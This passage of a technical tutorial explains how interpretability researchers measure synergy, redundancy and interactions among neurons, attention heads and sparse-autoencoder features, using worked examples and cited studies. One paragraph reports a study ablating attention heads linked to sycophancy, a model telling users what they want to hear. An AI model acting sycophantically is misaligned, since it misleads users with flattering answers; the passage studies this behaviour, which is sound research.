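S is the same under every definition, because it is calculated only from ordinary mutual information. If none of the four parts is negative (some newer definitions allow negative parts), synergy is at least S when S is positive, and redundancy is at least the absolute value of S when S is negative. All three definitions in the table give at least 0.25 bits of redundancy. Reporting the three mutual informations together with S is therefore safer than reporting only synergy, which depends on the definition.

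### What neuroscientists learned from pairs

The formula for S comes from the study of correlated neurons, though other fields have adopted it. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Genetics, Gender and Age in Cancer Patients* is one example. Among the neuroscientists who used it were Schneidman, Bialek and Berry (2003), who distinguished three kinds of independence that *Distributed representations of prediction error signals across the cortical hierarchy are synergistic* also lists. Two neurons have activity independence if the response of one gives no information about the response of the other. They have conditional independence if this is true whenever the stimulus is fixed. They have information independence if S is zero. A single identity connects the three:

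S = I(A1; A2 | F) − I(A1; A2)

The first term measures how strongly the two responses depend on each other when F is fixed, and the second measures their dependence overall. In the exclusive-or, the units are unrelated overall, but once we know F, either unit determines the other, so S is 1 − 0 = 1. For two copies, S is 0 − 1 = −1. The correlation between two units therefore isn't enough to establish whether they are redundant.

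In a retina, the first term includes random noise that affects both cells. An image network normally has no such noise, so the dependence must come from other properties of the image, such as the cars in the example with cats.

*Information theoretic measures of neural and behavioural coupling predict representational drift* applied partial information decomposition to all pairs of recorded neurons in mice running a maze. It notes that a pair would look highly redundant if the two neurons shared tuning to a second external variable or excited each other, and highly synergistic if their tuning to that variable was dissimilar or they inhibited each other. The statistics therefore don't reveal how the neurons are connected.

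A further question is whether pairs are enough to describe a population. Schneidman and colleagues (2006), in *Weak pairwise correlations imply strongly correlated network states in a neural population*, studied the salamander retina. According to *Understanding brain networks and brain organization* (2014), they recorded 40 cells at once and described each moment as a word of 40 binary digits, one per cell. Most correlations between cells were weak. Treating the cells as independent was a good approximation for many pairs but failed completely for the whole population, because small errors multiply. If ten independent cells each fire in 5% of time windows, all ten will fire together about once in 10 trillion windows. Even weak correlations can make this far more common.

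A pairwise model corrects for this without listing all 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) possible words. It gives each pattern x of active and silent cells the probability

P(x) = (1/Z) · exp(Σ hᵢxᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ)

The numbers hᵢ set how often each cell fires, the numbers Jᵢⱼ set how often each pair fires together, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the least structured distribution that reproduces those rates. For 40 cells it needs 820 numbers, 40 for the cells and 780 for the pairs.

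*When do microcircuits produce beyond-pairwise correlations?* (Barreiro, Gjorgjieva and colleagues, 2014) summarises evidence that pairwise interactions capture the activity of retinal cells almost completely under some conditions, but that other conditions require higher-order terms. In *Searching for Collective Behavior in a Large Network of Sensory Neurons*, Tkačik, Marre and colleagues (2014) modelled up to 120 salamander neurons responding to natural movies. For groups of 40 or more, the pairwise model needed an additional term for how many cells fire at the same time.

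These models describe which patterns of activity occur, while S measures what the patterns reveal about a feature. The difference matters in the exclusive-or, where any two of the three variables (the two units and F) are independent, so a pairwise model of all three would find no structure. *Statistical Dark Matter* (2026) argues that synergy becomes far more prominent in larger sets of variables, which most current techniques don't examine. It leaves to future work how much synergy pairwise models miss in real data.

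### Errors from limited data

Estimates of mutual information are too high when data is scarce, because chance patterns look like information. The error grows with the number of possible joint responses. If we sort an activation into m ranges and F into k values, the error for N inputs is approximately

(m − 1)(k − 1) / (2N · ln 2) bits

With 10 ranges per unit, a yes-or-no feature and 1,000 inputs, this error is 0.006 bits for a single unit. For a pair, which has 100 joint ranges, it is 0.071 bits. Subtracting the two single-unit errors leaves about 0.058 bits, which is the synergy that two units unrelated to F would appear to have. With 10,000 inputs, the apparent synergy would be 0.006 bits.

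The usual check is to shuffle the values of F among the inputs, which destroys any real relationship, and recalculate S. Repeating this many times shows how much apparent synergy arises by chance, and the researcher can subtract the average from the original S. Riedl and Rosas describe this kind of correction for a related measure of emergence.

### Synergy inside artificial networks

*Information-Theoretic Progress Measures reveal Grokking is an Emergent Phase Transition* (Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo, 2024) measured synergy during grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later starts answering new ones correctly. The network had 250 hidden neurons and learned the clock-like addition described earlier, but on a 97-hour clock instead of a 113-hour one.

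The 250 neurons have far too many subsets to test, so Clauw and colleagues first sorted them into 10 clusters of similar neurons. For every combination of clusters, they calculated the O-information:

Ω = (n − 2)·H(Z) + Σ [H(Zⱼ) − H(Z without Zⱼ)]

Here Z is the set of n clusters and Zⱼ is one of them. Ω is positive when redundancy dominates and negative when synergy does. For three variables, Ω equals −S with any one of them as F, so synergy and redundancy can cancel in Ω too. Clauw and colleagues tracked the most synergistic and most redundant combinations during training.

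With weak weight decay (a penalty that keeps the weights small), redundancy was high at first. It then fell rapidly as synergy rose. Both dropped for a while and recovered, and then synergy fell as accuracy on new examples rose. Stronger weight decay produced a larger peak in synergy and faster generalisation, but when it was so strong that the network never generalised, synergy was lower.

Clauw and colleagues suggest that an early peak in synergy may predict grokking, but say that confirming this needs more models and statistical tests. They also trained the synergistic neurons on their own, with all others set to zero. In one setting, these neurons generalised sooner than the whole network. But in the models with the clearest synergistic phase, they did not differ much from the remaining neurons, so there is little reason yet to think that synergy identifies the neurons responsible for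 generalisation. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) places the study among several accounts that treat grokking as a transition but do not yet agree with one another.

The method has two further limits. First, no term in Ω represents the answer to the sum, so Ω measures synergy between clusters, which may have little to do with the task. Second, Clauw and colleagues estimated entropy with a method that reshapes each variable's distribution into a bell curve and then relies on correlations. All correlations in an exclusive-or are zero, so this estimator would find no synergy there, though it can detect synergy in which one unit subtracts an unwanted signal from another.

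Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, looked for synergy between attention heads in models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They had each model write 100 tokens in response to prompts ranging from grammar to abstract reasoning, and recorded the size of each head's output at every token. For each pair of heads, they calculated how much synergy and how much redundancy persisted from one token to the next. They then averaged each measure for each head, ranked the heads by both averages, and subtracted one rank from the other.

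Heads in the middle layers ranked as the most synergistic, while those in early and late layers were mainly redundant. In Pythia-1B, this pattern was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually. Ablating heads in order of synergy changed the models' output more than ablating them in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads also reduced accuracy on math problems more than adding it to the most redundant heads or to random ones.

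The noise experiment shows that these heads matter, but it doesn't show that synergy is the reason. The synergistic heads are concentrated in the middle layers, whereas the random ones came from the whole model, so the difference may be due to depth. The ranking is also relative, so some heads would be labeled "synergistic" even if redundancy dominated everywhere. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only the size of each head's output, as a single number, and did not study the models' neurons. Their target was the later activity of the same two heads, so the results don't show which feature of the text any pair encodes.

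### Removing one unit or both

The second measure needs no information theory. Let D1 be the damage from ablating unit 1, D2 the damage from ablating unit 2, and D12 the damage from ablating both. The ablation interaction is

D12 − D1 − D2

The table gives the damage in points of accuracy for three invented pairs. In the last column, the researcher removes both units and then restores unit 1.

| Pair | Remove unit 1 | Remove unit 2 | Remove both | Interaction | Gain from restoring unit 1 |
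|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 0 | 0 | 10 | +10 | 10 |
| Needed jointly | 10 | 10 | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Separate jobs | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 10 |

Each unit in the backup pair can fill in for the other, so a researcher who removes them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. In the pair needed jointly, removing one unit makes the other useless, so adding up their separate effects would count the same 10 points twice.

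Units that duplicate each other have a negative S, but their interaction is positive if the network uses them as backups. In this case, the positive interaction is a sign that the units can replace each other, though people sometimes call it synergy because the joint damage exceeds the sum of the individual damages.

Positive interactions occur in real models, for example among the attention heads that GPT-2 small uses to complete "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that ablating the three main heads changes the model's preference for "Mary" over "John", originally 2.57, by only 0.28. Eight other heads act as backups, and ablating them together with the main heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

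*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) measured groups of heads involved in sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Ablating ten heads together had 0.96 times the sum of their separate effects for one type of sycophancy, and 1.27 to 1.48 times the sum for two others. The paper measured these effects by KL divergence, which is how far the model's output probabilities move. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change. If removing either of two heads lowers the same score by one unit and removing both lowers it by two, the divergence from removing both is four times that from removing one, or twice the sum. Ratios of this size can therefore arise even when the heads' effects on the score add up. Gong and colleagues avoid this problem by defining the interaction on the model's raw scores, where effects that add up give an interaction of zero.

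Accuracy has the opposite problem. If removing either of two units lowers an 80-point score by 60 points, removing both can lower it by at most 80, so the interaction is −40 or lower even if the two units have unrelated functions.

### Sharing the damage between units

Researchers often want one importance score per unit that takes interactions into account. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, borrow a rule from game theory for dividing a reward among players. Imagine adding the units to the network one at a time in random order. A unit's Shapley value is the average change in performance when it joins, over all possible orders:

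φᵢ = average over orders of [V(units already present + i) − V(units already present)]

V is the network's performance when only a given set of units is working. Ghorbani and Zou show that the Shapley value is the only way to divide the total performance that gives zero to units that never make a difference, gives equal values to interchangeable units, and, when V is a sum of several scores, gives each unit the sum of its values for those scores.

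With two units, each joins first in half of the orderings. A unit in the backup pair adds 10 points if it joins first and nothing if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 5. A unit in the pair needed jointly adds nothing if it joins first and 10 if it joins second, which also gives 5. In general, a unit's value is its own ablation damage plus half of the interaction. The Shapley value corrects the mistake of giving the backup units zero, but it is the same for two pairs that work in opposite ways, so we still need the separate and joint damages to tell them apart.

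A network with n units has 2ⁿ subsets, so Ghorbani and Zou estimate the values from random orderings of the units. They skip subsets where the network barely works and focus on units that may be among the most important. They scored 17,216 channels, which they call filters, in the image classifier Inception-v3. Removing the ten channels with the highest values reduced accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 reduced it to 8%. Removing 20 random channels made no difference. The experiment doesn't measure how the channels interact.

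### Later layers can hide the damage

A backup unit can be inactive until another unit is damaged. Suppose a layer contains the signal f, which is 5 when a feature is present and 0 otherwise. A later unit outputs a = f, and a unit after that computes b = ReLU(f − a). The network's output is a + b. Normally b is zero. If we set a to zero when the feature is present, b rises to 5 and the output doesn't change. Removing b alone also changes nothing, but removing both makes the output zero.

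In the intact network, b never varies, so it gives 0 bits about any feature, and S is zero for any pair that includes it. Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of single components in an intact model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup of this kind from a component that does nothing. They therefore remove the main heads and measure how much this increases the effect of ablating each candidate. In GPT-2 small, this method ranked a known backup head above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed three other heads, which caused similar damage, the figure was 40%, below the 50% expected by chance. The increase therefore depends on which heads are missing and isn't a general response to damage.

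Removing the main heads while holding the backups at their original outputs sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct name, which shows that the backups had been compensating for the loss of the main heads.

Compensation can be nearly complete. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) ablated the five strongest induction heads in several models. These heads attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, which helps a model continue repeated text. Ablating them removed up to 63.7% of the benefit that the models get from repetition. The loss was smallest in GPT-2 medium (4.7%) and GPT-2 large (3.6%).

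In four models where the five heads did matter, the interaction was reversed. Removing a larger group that included the five heads did much less damage than the total from removing the five heads and the rest of the group separately. So the two parts depended on each other, at least to some extent. A small effect from a single ablation is weak evidence that a unit is unimportant, but we can't assume that a backup exists either.

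### Where the two measures disagree

S depends only on the activations and the feature, while the ablation interaction also depends on what later layers do. Suppose two units both output 5 when a feature is present and 0 when it is absent, and the feature is present in half of the inputs. S is −1 in every row of this table. The damage is how much the next stage's output falls when the researcher sets the units to zero while the feature is present.

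| What the next stage computes | Remove one | Remove both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (it ignores both units) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The smaller of a1 + a2 and 5 | 0 | 5 | +5 |
| a1 + a2 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| ReLU(a1 + a2 − 5) | 5 | 5 | −5 |

In the first row, the information is present but unused. The same may be true of some neurons found with sparse probes, such as those that predicted a person's gender or occupation but could be removed with little effect. In the last row, the two units carry identical information, but the network needs both because one alone doesn't reach the threshold. An exclusive-or pair can have an S of +1 and no interaction if nothing in the later layers extracts the difference. The dormant unit b carries no information in the intact network but has a large interaction.

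So we can't use S to predict what an ablation will do, or an interaction to infer what a pair encodes. A strong claim that two units jointly encode a feature needs both kinds of evidence.

### What to put in a unit's place

Setting a unit to zero may not remove its signal, because zero may be an unusual value for that unit. If a unit rests at 5 and signals by rising or falling from there, zero is a strong signal. Ghorbani and Zou therefore replace each channel's output with its average over a set of images, which blocks the channel's information while keeping the average signal to the next layer the same.

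This choice can change the interaction. In the last row of the table, each unit has an average activation of 2.5. When the feature is present, replacing one unit's activation with this average reduces the output from 5 to ReLU(5 + 2.5 − 5) = 2.5, and replacing both reduces it to 0. The damage is 2.5 for each unit alone and 5 for both, so the interaction is 0 instead of −5.

For the backup pair in the second row, replacing both units with their averages leaves the output at 5, so the replacement seems to do no damage. The error appears only when the feature is absent and the output is 5 instead of 0. Researchers who use averages should therefore also test inputs without the feature.

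Averages can also put a pair at a point in the activation plane that no input produces. In the exclusive-or example, each unit is at 0 or 5, so the average point, (2.5, 2.5), never occurs. Copying both activations from one other input avoids this, but the result then depends on which input the researcher chooses.

Activation patching uses such copies in the opposite direction. The researcher runs the model on an altered prompt and restores selected activations from the original prompt to see how much of the original behaviour returns. For the backup pair, restoring one unit recovers all 10 points, while removing one loses none, so the two tests would give very different estimates of the unit's importance. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) compared patching with setting the same components to zero in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and the effect sizes differed substantially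 in all five cases tested.

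## Finding the units that belong together

Researchers found most of the pairs described so far by following a hint, such as two neurons that prefer similar curves or a phrase they wanted to trace. Without a hint, they have to search through the possible combinations. Each layer of GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, which form about 4.7 million pairs, 4.8 billion triples and 3.7 trillion sets of four.

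Calculating a correlation for every pair is quick, but finding out what each pair does takes much longer. At 1,000 runs of the model per second, ablating every pair on 100 prompts would take five and a half days, and ablating every triple would take 15 years. Testing every pair would also produce about 4,700 false positives in the layer if one unrelated pair in 1,000 passed by chance. Researchers therefore use a faster method to propose groups of units and then test only those.

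### Grouping neurons that are active together

Researchers usually start with a table of activations that has a row for each input and a column for each neuron. They calculate the correlation between every pair of columns, then run a clustering algorithm to group neurons that correlate strongly with one another. This method needs no labels and works well for near duplicates, such as two units that both respond to dogs.

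Pairwise correlation does badly when neurons share a code for a rare feature. Suppose that two of the "social security" neurons each fire on 1% of tokens, that the phrase accounts for 1 token in 100,000, and that the neurons are otherwise unrelated. Their correlation is only about 0.001. With 4.7 million pairs to compare, it would take roughly 25 million tokens to distinguish this correlation from the largest ones that arise by chance. Even then, any broader similarity, such as a weak preference for the same language, could hide it.

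Most clustering algorithms also put each neuron in a single cluster, but a polysemantic neuron belongs to a different group for each of its features. The two units in the exclusive-or example are uncorrelated, even though together they carry one bit of information.

### Splitting activations into overlapping groups

Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) lets a neuron belong to several groups. It approximates the table of activations A as a product of two smaller tables,

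A ≈ S · G

where each row of G is a group of neurons, with a weight for each neuron, and S lists how much of each group is present in each input. The algorithm chooses S and G to make the squared error as small as possible without using any negative numbers.

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, an interactive article about the image classifier GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), applies NMF to one image at a time, so each row of the table is a position in the image. This invented example has three channels and two groups, A = (2, 1, 0) and B = (0, 1, 3).

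| Position | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Amount of A | Amount of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| left ear | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| right ear | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| grass | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| ear against grass | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Channel 2 responds to both ears and grass, so its activation alone is ambiguous, but the groups separate the two. In a real layer with 196 positions and 512 channels, an image produces 100,352 activations, which six groups summarise in 4,248 numbers.

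Without the rule against negative numbers, one group could cancel part of another, and the approximation would be more accurate. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) still prefers NMF because its groups seem more independent and meaningful, a judgement based on experience rather than measurement. The article also warns that any grouping loses information and that each image needs its own groups, so a group found in one photograph does not by itself show what the network does in general.

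NMF can also fit the same activations equally well with different groups, so the activations alone don't determine which groups are right. Suppose two units output (5, 0) for a cat and (5, 5) for a car. The groups (1, 0) and (1, 1) reproduce both outputs exactly, and so do the groups (1, 0) and (0, 1). The car has its own group in the first pair but is a mixture of both groups in the second.

### Clustering the inputs instead

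Klindt and colleagues grouped images rather than neurons, by running the K-means algorithm on the activations of 256 neurons in an early layer of ResNet50. K-means starts with K centres. It assigns each image to the centre whose direction is closest to that of the image's activations, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats these two steps. Each final centre is a direction that gives a weight to every neuron in the layer, so the method finds joint codes but does not narrow them down to a few neurons.

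The images that most excited these directions tended to look more alike than those for single neurons. Klindt and colleagues scored this similarity with a computer model of human perception, using the top five images for each direction. K-means also scored better than NMF, two older factorisation methods and a small sparse autoencoder. (The average scores were −0.0159 for K-means and −0.0188 for the best autoencoder, in arbitrary units where higher is better.) When the researchers divided the neurons into a more interpretable half and a less interpretable half, K-means found better directions in both, so neurons with no clear meaning individually can still have one jointly.

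Two problems limit what the comparison shows. The similarity model agreed only moderately with human judgements, and only in early layers. More importantly, K-means directions also beat single neurons in networks with random, untrained weights. Similar pictures cause similar activations even in such a network, so averaging over a cluster of pictures tends to give a coherent direction whether or not the network has learned anything.

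The same researchers tested all 32,640 pairs of neurons in the layer. For each pair, they put the two activations on a common scale, added them, and checked whether the images that most excited the sum looked more alike than those for the better of the two neurons. They call the gain "synergy", though it measures image similarity rather than information in bits. The gain was negative for most pairs. It was slightly higher on average for more strongly correlated pairs, but some uncorrelated pairs also had a very interpretable sum, and a search by correlation would have missed them. The researchers found the same pattern in recordings from 449 sites in the visual cortex of monkeys.

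### Starting from a known concept

If a researcher has a concept in mind, labelled examples can show which units encode it. The sparse probes described earlier do this for language models. For image classifiers, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) learned a weight for every filter in a layer so that the weighted sum of their activations would detect the concept, a method they presented in *Net2Vec*. They used the Broden dataset, which has more than 60,000 images with labels for 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes.

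In their segmentation task, the network has to mark where in the image the concept is. A filter counts as active at a position if its activation there is among its top 0.5% over the whole dataset. The prediction is

M = σ( Σ wₖ · [filter k is active] )

where the bracket is 1 or 0 and σ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. Positions above 0.5 count as marked. The score is the intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of positions that are both marked and correct, divided by the number that are either. In a second task, classification, the weighted sum only has to tell whether the concept is anywhere in the image.

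To find out how many filters a concept needs, Fong and Vedaldi kept the filters with the largest weights and retrained using only those. In the fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet, segmentation was best with 8 filters for materials and for parts of objects, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. For classification, scenes needed about 15 filters, and most other categories stopped improving by 50. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023), which compares several methods of this kind, follows their recommendation and uses 16.

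These figures depend partly on the method. Segmentation of materials and parts got worse beyond eight filters, even though adding filters can't remove information. Fong and Vedaldi attribute the drop to unstable training. The figure for colours may be too high because of the 0.5% rule. If a colour covers 10% of all positions, a filter that is active at 0.5% of them can't score above 0.05, even if all of those positions contain the colour. Many filters together can cover more of the colour's area. Classification uses average activations without the cut-off, so it doesn't have this problem, and combinations did better there too.

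In that layer, the learned combination did at least as well as the best single filter for 75.7% of concepts in segmentation and 88.1% in classification. Of the 133 concepts for which it did worse in classification, 103 had 20 or fewer positive training examples, so their weights were probably overfitted.

Concepts also shared filters. In the first layer, about 15% of the filters were each the best single filter for segmenting at least 20 concepts, whereas an even split would give each filter about 11. A shared filter isn't always polysemantic. One filter in the fifth layer was good at finding sheep, horses and cows, and it seems to respond to the torso of a farm animal.

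A filter's own score was a fair guide to its weight. In the fifth layer, the two correlated significantly for 82% of concepts. However, this calculation treated negative weights as zero, so it provides little evidence about filters that help by subtracting, like the unit that detects cats only by ruling out cars. Fong and Vedaldi note that their approach is limited to linear combinations. It also can't find features that nobody has labeled.

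### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels and uses the same directions for every input. It takes the activations x of a layer, computes a longer list of feature strengths f, and rebuilds the activations from them:

f = ReLU(W₁(x − b) + c)

x′ = W₂f + b

The columns of W₂ are the learned directions, each of length 1. In the standard version, training minimises

|x − x′|² + λ · Σ fᵢ

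The first part penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises the use of directions, and λ sets how strongly.

This penalty settles the question that NMF left open. To rebuild the car's activations, (5, 5), from the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), the SAE needs strengths of 5 and 5, which add a penalty of 10λ. With a single diagonal direction, (0.71, 0.71), it needs a strength of 7.1, and the penalty is 7.1λ. The SAE will therefore learn the diagonal direction if cars are common enough to justify a direction of their own.

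But it would do the same for the basketball in the colour-and-shape pair, which activates the "round" and "orange" units at 7 each. The penalty would be 14λ with two directions and 9.9λ with one diagonal direction. The SAE may thus learn a "round orange" direction even if the network represents roundness and colour as separate features. The "round" direction would then not activate for basketballs. Researchers call this absorption, because the narrower direction takes over some of the broader one's cases. In a related fault, feature splitting, a larger SAE replaces one direction with several narrower ones.

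Arora and colleagues cite both faults and add a third. An SAE reconstructs the activations imperfectly, and whatever it leaves out can still affect the network's output, so an explanation in terms of SAE features includes an error term that nobody can interpret. SAEs are also awkward for studying how features develop during training, because tracking the features takes extra computation. In several applications, simpler methods that use labels have done better than SAEs.

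Claflin makes a more radical criticism, that SAEs miss interactions between features. This is plausible because an SAE rebuilds activations as a sum. If two features together produce something that neither produces alone, the SAE must either use another direction for the combination or leave it in the error. The claim has limited support so far. Adding interaction terms to an autoencoder would normally reduce its error just by giving it more parameters, so a better fit wouldn't be enough to confirm the claim. A stronger test would be to change only the interaction term and check whether the network's output changes as predicted.

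### Units or directions

The choice of method reflects a long dispute about whether single units deserve special attention. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, argued that meaning lies in the whole space of activations and not in individual units. For a layer with activations φ(x), they looked for the images x that gave the highest value of φ(x)·v, where v is a direction in activation space. If v has a single non-zero entry, these are the images that most excite one unit. The images for random directions seemed to have just as much in common as the images for single units. In a network trained on handwritten digits, one random direction picked out digits with a round stroke at the top.

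Their evidence was rows of images for the reader to inspect, with no measurement, and it covered only the images with the highest values along each direction. Similar images have similar activations, and therefore similar values along any direction, so the top few images will tend to look alike whichever direction is chosen.

*Network Dissection* (2017) replaced inspection with a count. It compares the top 0.5% of each unit's activations with every concept in Broden and counts the unit as a detector for a concept if the IoU is above 0.04. A layer's score is the number of different concepts its units detect. Randomly rotating a layer of AlexNet reduced this score by 80%, even though the rotated layer contained exactly the same information, because the next layer could undo the rotation and leave the network's output unchanged. So how well a layer distinguishes between images does not explain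 why its units detect more concepts than random directions do.

This is much stronger evidence than the rows of images, but a unit needs little overlap with a concept to count as a detector. If a unit is active at 100 positions and a concept is present at 100, an overlap of 8 is enough, giving an IoU of 8/192, or 0.042. The scores also depend on which concepts have labels. Human judgements offer some reassurance. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer study of the method, reports that people accepted a short description for 194 of the 256 units in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer.

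Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that a concept often aligns with a combination of several units. They measured single units because they wanted to know how far the network separates concepts by itself. Their result therefore doesn't conflict with Net2Vec or the K-means experiment. Random directions are harder to interpret than units, but directions chosen to fit a concept or a cluster of images are often easier. An earlier study of 159 neurons in a face area of monkeys had concluded that individual neurons separate the properties of faces. When Klindt and colleagues reanalysed the recordings, the K-means directions separated these properties even better.

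Leavitt and Morcos also objected that a selective unit may be easy to notice without being important. They trained image classifiers with an extra term that discouraged units from preferring particular classes. The networks could lose much of this selectivity with little or no loss of accuracy, and encouraging selectivity made them perform worse. This shows that a network can do without class-selective units, but an ordinary network may still use the ones it has. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), a later defence of studying single units, relies on experiments that changed the units' activations as well as observing them. It concedes that the approach depends on interpretable units emerging during training, and that training networks to have better ones is an open problem.

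Another response is to give each unit a richer label. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, searched for logical formulas that combine concepts with "and", "or" and "not". Suppose a unit is active at 100 positions, 50 on cats and 50 on cars, in a dataset with 100 positions of each.

| Label | Overlap | Union | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 50 | 150 | 0.33 |
| cat or car | 100 | 200 | 0.50 |
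| (cat or car) and not dark | 100 | 140 | 0.71 |

The formula in the last row excludes the 60 dark positions where the unit is inactive. It describes the unit far better than "cat" does. But a longer formula can always fit at least as well as a shorter one, so the researcher has to check the fit on new images. Even if the formula is accurate, telling whether the image shows a cat or a car still requires a second unit.

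One difficulty with directions, which *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) points out, is that the same direction can have different effects at different strengths. In a linear network, doubling the activation along a direction would double its effect. In a network with rectifiers, it may also switch later neurons on or off. For example, if r is the activation along the direction and two later neurons compute ReLU(r − 3) and ReLU(r − 8), then raising r from 5 to 10 changes their outputs from (2, 0) to (7, 2).

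### Circuits made of neurons

In language models, most researchers moved from neurons to SAEs because they believed neurons were too polysemantic to be useful. Arora and colleagues tested this belief by looking for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, holding everything outside each circuit at its average activation. In their verb-agreement task, the model continued phrases such as "the secretaries near the cars", and they measured how much it preferred the correct verb form to the incorrect one.

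A circuit's faithfulness is the share of this preference that it preserves. If the preference is 4 in the full model, 0 with everything ablated and 3.6 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is 0.9. The researchers also ablated only the circuit, which should leave almost no preference if the circuit includes everything important.

About 200 of the model's 458,752 neurons for each token were enough for a nearly perfect result on both measures. Circuits made of SAE features needed to be about the same size to reach a given faithfulness. Neurons were also competitive with SAEs in two Gemma 2 models.

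Two changes account for the difference from earlier studies. The first was to use the neurons' activations themselves, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Earlier comparisons had used what the neuron layer adds to the residual stream, which is those activations multiplied by a matrix and has no privileged basis. SAEs still did somewhat better until Arora and colleagues also changed how they ranked the neurons. Their method, RelP, multiplies the change in each neuron's activation by the neuron's estimated effect on the output. It estimates that effect with every nonlinearity frozen at its current setting.

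The result removes one argument for SAEs, but equal size doesn't mean that neurons are equally easy to understand. The sentences also followed four simple templates. A second task gives a better idea of what the neurons mean. The researchers asked the chat version of the model which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas, traced 257 neurons, and picked out 23 with informative descriptions. These fell into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Multiplying a group's activations by a chosen factor changed the model's top answer for every group except "state".

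Some neurons' descriptions didn't match their group's role. In the "Dallas" group, one neuron responds mainly to Houston. In the "say Austin" group, one responds to words that end in "un". A reader would be unlikely to guess from these labels alone what the neurons do here, though their groups have clear effects. But changing the activation of just one neuron in the "say a capital" group could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions tested. The same circuit can therefore contain a neuron whose own label nearly explains its role and others that make sense only as part of a group.

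Tracing circuits also reduces the number of pairs to consider. For the verb task, the researchers took the top 1,000 neurons, which form 499,500 pairs, and estimated how strongly one neuron in each pair affects the other. Keeping about 100,000 of these connections preserved over 80% of the model's preference. These connections are far fewer than the possible pairs in the model, but still too many for a person to read.

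### A shared cause or a shared feature

The 23 neurons had to be grouped by hand, which is impractical for larger circuits. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) automated this step in *ADAG*. They found that neurons that respond to the same input tokens often have opposite effects on the output, so grouping neurons only by when they are active would wrongly put them together.

ADAG therefore compares two things for each pair of neurons: which input tokens activate them, and which output words they promote or suppress. Let p be the similarity of their inputs and q the similarity of their outputs, with negative values replaced by zero. The combined score is the harmonic mean,

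2pq / (p + q)

If p is 0.9 and q is 0.3, the score is 0.45. If p is 0.9 and the output similarity is −0.8, q becomes zero and so does the score, whereas an ordinary average of p and q would be 0.45. The researchers average the scores over many prompts and use these averages to cluster the neurons.

Arora and colleagues sorted the neurons into 64 clusters for the questions about state capitals. In clusters made by ordinary K-means, 10.3% of the pairs had effects of opposite sign on every output considered, compared with 0.0% in clusters made with the harmonic mean. This comparison is somewhat one-sided, since they designed the score to avoid such pairs, but it does confirm that such pairs are common enough to matter.

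Two units can also share a cause without having opposite effects. Suppose that a = 2s + c and b = 2s + t, where s measures how rural a scene looks, c how much it looks like a cow and t how much it looks like a tractor. If s, c and t are uncorrelated and have equal variance, a and b have a correlation of 0.8. Their sum is a good indicator of a rural scene, so most of the methods above would propose the pair as a code for one, even if the network uses a only to recognise cows and b only to recognise tractors.

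Comparing only scenes with the same s doesn't show whether the pair is the network's code for the countryside, because the correlation would disappear either way. We have to find out how later layers use the two activations. One way is to raise a and lower b by the same amount, which leaves their sum unchanged.

| What the next layer computes | Raise a by 1 | Raise b by 1 | Raise a and lower b |
|---|---|---|---|
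| a + b | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| a − b | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| a and b separately | a's output +1 | b's output +1 | a's output +1, b's output −1 |

The top row is the only one where the exchange has no effect, as we would expect if the network used the pair solely for what the two units share. The second row corresponds to the neurons in ADAG that have similar inputs and opposite effects. If later layers weight the two units unequally, the researcher has to exchange them in proportion to those weights. Both activations should also stay within the range that real inputs produce. An ablation interaction can't replace this test, because it is zero in all three rows.

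Because the "social security" neurons are polysemantic, raising one and lowering another would probably disturb how the network processes other phrases, even if it uses only the neurons' sum to recognise this one. The researcher should therefore check the effect only on predictions that depend on "social security".
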